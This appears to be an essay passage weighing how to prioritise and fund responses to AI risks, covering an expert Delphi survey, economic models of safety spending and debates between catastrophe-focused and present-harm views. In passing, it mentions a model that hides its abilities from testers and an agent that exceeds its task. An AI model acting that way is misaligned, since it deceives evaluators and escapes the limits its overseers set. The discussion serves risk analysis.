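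The 10% figures look alarmingly high. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because they didn't ask about the combined chance of the risks, which are probably correlated. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do.

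The experts' comments suggest another reason, which is that the percentages mix the chance of a disaster with the chance that ordinary losses will add up to a very large total. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, and another wrote the same about AI financial scams. Over five years, $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion, the threshold for level 5, so these experts were evidently counting a steady stream of smaller losses as a catastrophe. An expert on overreliance instead supported a severity estimate with a single court case, in which a lawyer's use of invented citations could cost $10,000.

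The experts' estimates may also include harm that would happen without AI. In a comment on Slattery's post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which introduced the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the estimates would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, experts might be blaming AI for dangers it hadn't increased. This is a serious concern for fraud and cyberattacks, which were costly long before chatbots were available.

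With pragmatic mitigations, the average estimated severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Only five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed above 5%. Risks that started high fell the most. Experts may have thought these were easier to reduce, but high estimates also have more room to fall.

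Nobody can calculate a return per dollar from these results, because the survey left experts to imagine the mitigations and their costs. Level 5 also includes both a catastrophe that kills 1 million people and one that causes a $100 billion loss without deaths. If a $50 billion program cut the chance of the deadly catastrophe by 10 percentage points, it would save 100,000 expected lives, a bargain at $500,000 per life. The same reduction in the chance of the financial catastrophe would prevent $10 billion in expected losses, so the program would cost five times as much as it saved.

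*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's summary of its survey, calls for stronger controls, enforceable rules and more international coordination. These may all be good ideas, but the survey can't show which would help most.

The survey also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization, disinformation, loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Three of these five usually develop gradually, so the experts weren't simply choosing the most dramatic risks.

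Overreliance on AI ranked 8th in concern but only 20th in severity. Only experts on overreliance rated its severity, so the two rankings come from different groups. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have found some risks outside their field especially memorable, or that the severity scale left out something they cared about. The second explanation seems more likely for overreliance, because the scale has no column for psychological harm or lost skills. One expert called the effects of overreliance silent and very hard to reverse. Another chose the related risk of losing human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected". Severity scores alone would give too little weight to how silent, hard to reverse or neglected a harm is.

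### Why average severity misleads

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results. Because the levels aren't equally spaced, the result can hide enormous differences in harm. Compare two invented risks, one that always causes level 3 harm and one with equal chances of level 1 and level 5:

1.0 × 3 = 3 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.

The first risk kills at most 99 people. If the second risk's harm consists of deaths, it has a 50% chance of killing more than 1 million people. Its expected toll is therefore over 500,000, at least 5,000 times that of the first. MIT FutureTech also reports the combined chance of levels 3, 4 and 5. By that measure, the first risk scores 100% and the second 50%, so the first looks twice as bad.

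The same problem appears in the real results, where false information and dangerous capabilities differ by only 0.05 points in average severity, even though experts gave dangerous capabilities a much higher chance of catastrophe. Someone allocating a budget needs the probability of each severity level and an estimate of how much harm each level involves, not the average.

Even the probability of catastrophe can mislead if people use different definitions of it. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths. Their expected toll is therefore at least

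0.0001 × 800 million = 80,000 to 0.0035 × 800 million = 2.8 million.

The Delphi estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities implies at least 215,000 expected deaths if every catastrophe kills just over 1 million people. The forecasters sound much less worried, but their estimates could imply more expected deaths than this.

### Economic models of spending on catastrophe

Economists have asked how much a whole society should pay to reduce such risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

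1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person,

which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or very roughly 5% of GDP. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. In the pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI's risk over the next decade is at least that high.

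The 5% figure depends on how well the spending works. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth $500 a year per person, or about 0.5% of GDP. Jones's full model accounts for this and still supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. The case for spending much more on extreme risks therefore doesn't depend on controversial views about future generations.

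DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reports that actual spending is 0.03% of what Jones thought could be justified. If the comparison is with 1% of American GDP, or about $300 billion, actual spending would be roughly $90 million a year. Such a low figure probably leaves out much of what AI companies spend on safety, but even ten times that amount would be far below Jones's minimum.

In a later presentation, Jones (2025) asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the wealth AI might bring. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, people should accept a 33% chance that AI kills everyone. If extra income loses its value faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because things like a fourth television add little to a rich person's well-being compared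 with staying alive.

But AI might help cure diseases. Jones found that if it halved death rates, even people who gain little from extra income should accept an extinction risk of about 25%. He reasons that a person dies whether the cause is cancer or AI, so only the total risk matters. This makes sense for someone thinking only about their own survival, but it leaves out the difference between a world in which people die of cancer and their children live on, and one in which nobody is left.

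*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a much stricter limit. In its main scenario, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, but a planner acting for all of society should still reject AI if the immediate risk of extinction is 0.28% or more. That is less than a hundredth of Jones's highest figure. Both analyses use standard economic models, and their limits differ largely because of assumptions that no experiment on AI could settle.

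*The Economics of p(doom)* also estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%, and concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the 10% is the most that complete safety would be worth, and the estimate doesn't show that any amount of spending would achieve it. The price people would pay for a perfect solution is therefore weak evidence about the value of real ones. Underinvestment is still likely, because spending is very low and the first few projects may be among the most useful.

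Society also faces several possible catastrophes at once. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that it can be a mistake to prevent all of them, even if preventing each one would be worthwhile on its own. In their model, the benefits of prevention add up while the costs multiply, because each project leaves people poorer and makes the next one more painful. For one common assumption about how money loses its value, the rule is to choose the projects that maximize

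V = (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s),

where B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and K = 1/(1 − c) − 1. Here w is the largest share of consumption people would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and c is the share that prevention actually costs.

For example, suppose there are three identical catastrophes. People would give up 30% of their consumption to prevent any one of them, and preventing each one costs 20% of consumption. B is then about 0.43 and K is 0.25.

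| Catastrophes prevented | V |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One | 1.43 / 1.25 ≈ 1.14 |
| Two | 1.86 / 1.56 ≈ 1.19 |
| Three | 2.29 / 1.95 ≈ 1.17 |

Society should prevent two of the three harms and accept the third. This reasoning matters only for projects that take a large share of a country's income, so an agency deciding whether to spend $10 million on checking insurance denials can ignore it.

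All these models compare safety with ordinary consumption, such as cars and holidays. Even if Jones is right that we should spend 1% of GDP on reducing catastrophic risk, his argument gives no reason to take the money from work on AI's other harms. Critics who fear that talk of extinction distracts from those harms could accept his estimate and still oppose any cut to that work.

### Arguments over what should come first

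People who would prioritize preventing catastrophe argue that an existential disaster is the one kind of mistake nobody can learn from or repair. They also point to its effect on future people. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild a civilization that might last for millions of years.

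The numbers can become enormous. If 100 million people are born every year for the next 10,000 years, extinction would prevent 1 trillion lives. Cutting its probability by one in a billion would then save

1 trillion / 1 billion = 1,000 expected lives,

ten times as many as spending $10 million on harm B. But nobody can tell whether a given project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, does nothing or slightly raises it. Philosophers also disagree about whether preventing someone's birth harms anyone. The argument is much more convincing when the risk is large and there is a plausible way to reduce it.

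The argument also applies only to existential risks. Humanity would recover from a disaster that killed 2 million people. Setting aside any wider damage the disaster does, the argument gives no reason to rank it above smaller failures that kill as many people in total.

People who would put measurable harms first reply that nobody can test the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Sætra and Danaher (2023) describe several such critics in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. One of them, Ryan Calo, wanted people to focus on problems such as privacy, bias and environmental damage because these "are actually happening".

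A practical advantage of working on measurable harms is that people can find out whether they are succeeding. If harm B kills about 2,000 people a year and the deaths are independent, chance alone would make the yearly count vary by about √2,000 ≈ 45. A program that prevented 100 of those deaths a year would probably show up in the figures within a few years. But if a program cut the yearly chance of catastrophe A from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000, the effect would almost certainly be invisible for centuries, so researchers could waste money on A for a whole career without knowing it.

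There is also an argument from justice. The Australian government owed the victims of Robodebt their money because it had taken it from them unlawfully. It would still have owed them that money even if spending it on something else could have prevented more harm.

However, a catastrophe is still possible when nobody can test its probability. People who fund only what they can measure may repeat the mistake of BP's managers, who watched the injury rate while the risk of an explosion grew. They may also overlook many middle-severity harms. Wrong insurance denials and lost professional skills are already happening, but hardly anyone counts them. Putting measurable harms first could therefore mean prioritizing robotaxi crashes and reported frauds over harms that are larger but more scattered.

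*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME essay by Brauner and Chan (2023), argues that people focused on future AI catastrophes and people focused on present harms have less to fight about than they think. Brauner and Chan, who helped write the 2023 statement on extinction and collect signatures for it, trace both kinds of harm to the same two root causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. For example, a healthcare system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most measured need by past spending, and it discriminated against Black patients because less money had been spent on them. The other is competition with little accountability, which leads organizations to release AI before they have checked it properly.

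They propose four remedies that could help with both kinds of harm:

- public oversight of the computing power and data that AI companies use
- independent audits of AI companies and their systems
- meaningful human control over critical decisions, and a ban on some very dangerous uses, such as autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and research on social effects, and less for making AI more capable

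Shared remedies are especially attractive to someone who doesn't know how bad a catastrophe would be. Imagine that $10 million spent on audits would cut both A and B, each by 60% as much as a specialized program would:

| How the $10 million is spent | Expected lives saved if A would kill 1 million | Expected lives saved if A would kill 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only on A | 10 | 10,000 |
| Only on B | 100 | 100 |
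| On audits that cut A by 0.6% and B by 3% | 66 | 6,060 |

Audits are never the best choice here, but they always save at least 60% as many lives as the best one. Choosing B alone could save only 1% as many. If audits were only a tenth as effective as specialized work, though, they would save about a tenth as many lives as the best choice in either case. Brauner and Chan give good reasons to think that shared remedies exist, but they don't estimate how well those remedies work, and they accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. For example, an audit for racial bias won't necessarily find a model that hides its abilities from testers.

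Others would focus on helping society withstand harm, whatever its cause. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly. They expect that how fast people and organizations change will determine how soon AI's effects arrive, so there may be time to reform institutions. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

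The best argument for resilience is that it doesn't require people to predict the next disaster correctly. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer whether a criminal, a rogue agent or a faulty update causes the failure. One expert in the Delphi study compared AI cyberattacks to earthquakes, which people can't prevent but can prepare for by building well and learning to rebuild. Resilience also helps at several levels of severity, because the same backup system can limit a level 3 failure and slow the spread of a level 5 one.

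Resilience works less well at both ends of the severity range. Nobody can rebuild after extinction, and backup systems don't help a tenant who pays $70 too much each month. Whether resilience is the most neglected defense depends on what another dollar would achieve, which will vary greatly between, say, hospital backups and a general effort to improve trust in government.

### Dividing the money

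Sætra and Danaher think both sides of the debate could learn from ordinary risk management. A chemical company's managers prepare for spills next month and for long-term changes that could end the business, without treating the two as rival concerns. Sætra and Danaher recommend that the effort spent on each risk be proportional to its size and that the responses fit together. They illustrate this with a risk matrix, a chart that sorts risks by likelihood and impact. They place extinction as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but lower in impact.

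A matrix is a reasonable way to start a conversation, but it hides the same information as an average severity score. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people and a 0.001% chance of killing 1 million could both go in the box for "low likelihood, very high impact", although the expected deaths are 80 million and 10. Some critics also reject the exercise for political reasons, because they think choosing which risks to put on the chart already gives some people's fears priority over others'. Sætra and Danaher doubt that a matrix would win over critics who believe a harmful ideology drives the concern about extinction. The two sides might still cooperate on specific measures, such as audits.

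A portfolio rule is more precise because it puts each additional sum wherever it prevents the most harm. The best projects are usually funded first, so the money often ends up spread across several dangers. In the table's invented example, danger A has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 5 million people. Each further $10 million saves fewer lives than the last.

| Expected lives saved by | 1st $10 million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
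|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on A | 50 | 40 | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| Spending on B | 100 | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 |

With $50 million, the best plan is to spend $30 million on B and $20 million on A, which saves an expected 286 lives, compared with 231 if all the money goes to B and 168 if it all goes to A.

The rule stops being useful when nobody knows A's probability. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that society has little or no experience of any particular kind of catastrophe, and that many come from new technologies. A foundation that misjudges the probability could follow the rule perfectly and still spend everything on the wrong danger. If A's yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the first $10 million spent on it saves only 5 lives, and the whole budget should go to B. If the chance is 1 in 100, the first $10 million saves 500 lives, and the whole budget should go to A.

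Averaging the estimates doesn't solve this, because the most pessimistic estimate still largely determines the budget. The average of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 270, and about 90% of that comes from the 1 in 100 estimate. The rule would then put $40 million into A and $10 million into B.

The same uncertainty affects other policies. For disasters that a company could inflict on others, Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose making one company fully liable, requiring it to hold enough money to cover a substantial loss, and taxing it on the expected harm beyond what it could pay. A $2 billion company with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage would owe

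1% × ($200 billion − $2 billion) = $1.98 billion.

This would give the company a strong reason to be careful. But if the chance is 0.01%, the correct tax is only $19.8 million, and regulators may have no good way to choose between the two.

One practical answer is to fix the shares in advance. Here is how three ways of spending the $50 million compare with the best possible plan at each end of the range:

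| Plan | Lives saved, as a share of the best plan, if A's chance is 1 in 10,000 | If A's chance is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 7% | 100% |
| All on B | 100% | 14% |
| $20 million on A, $30 million on B | 89% | 65% |

The fixed split avoids the worst mistakes even if nobody knows the probability. But no calculation shows that these shares are right, and a protected budget can keep funding work that achieves nothing. The foundation could check its spending on B by counting deaths. For A, it would need indirect evidence, such as whether developers now take hours instead of weeks to catch an agent that exceeds its task.
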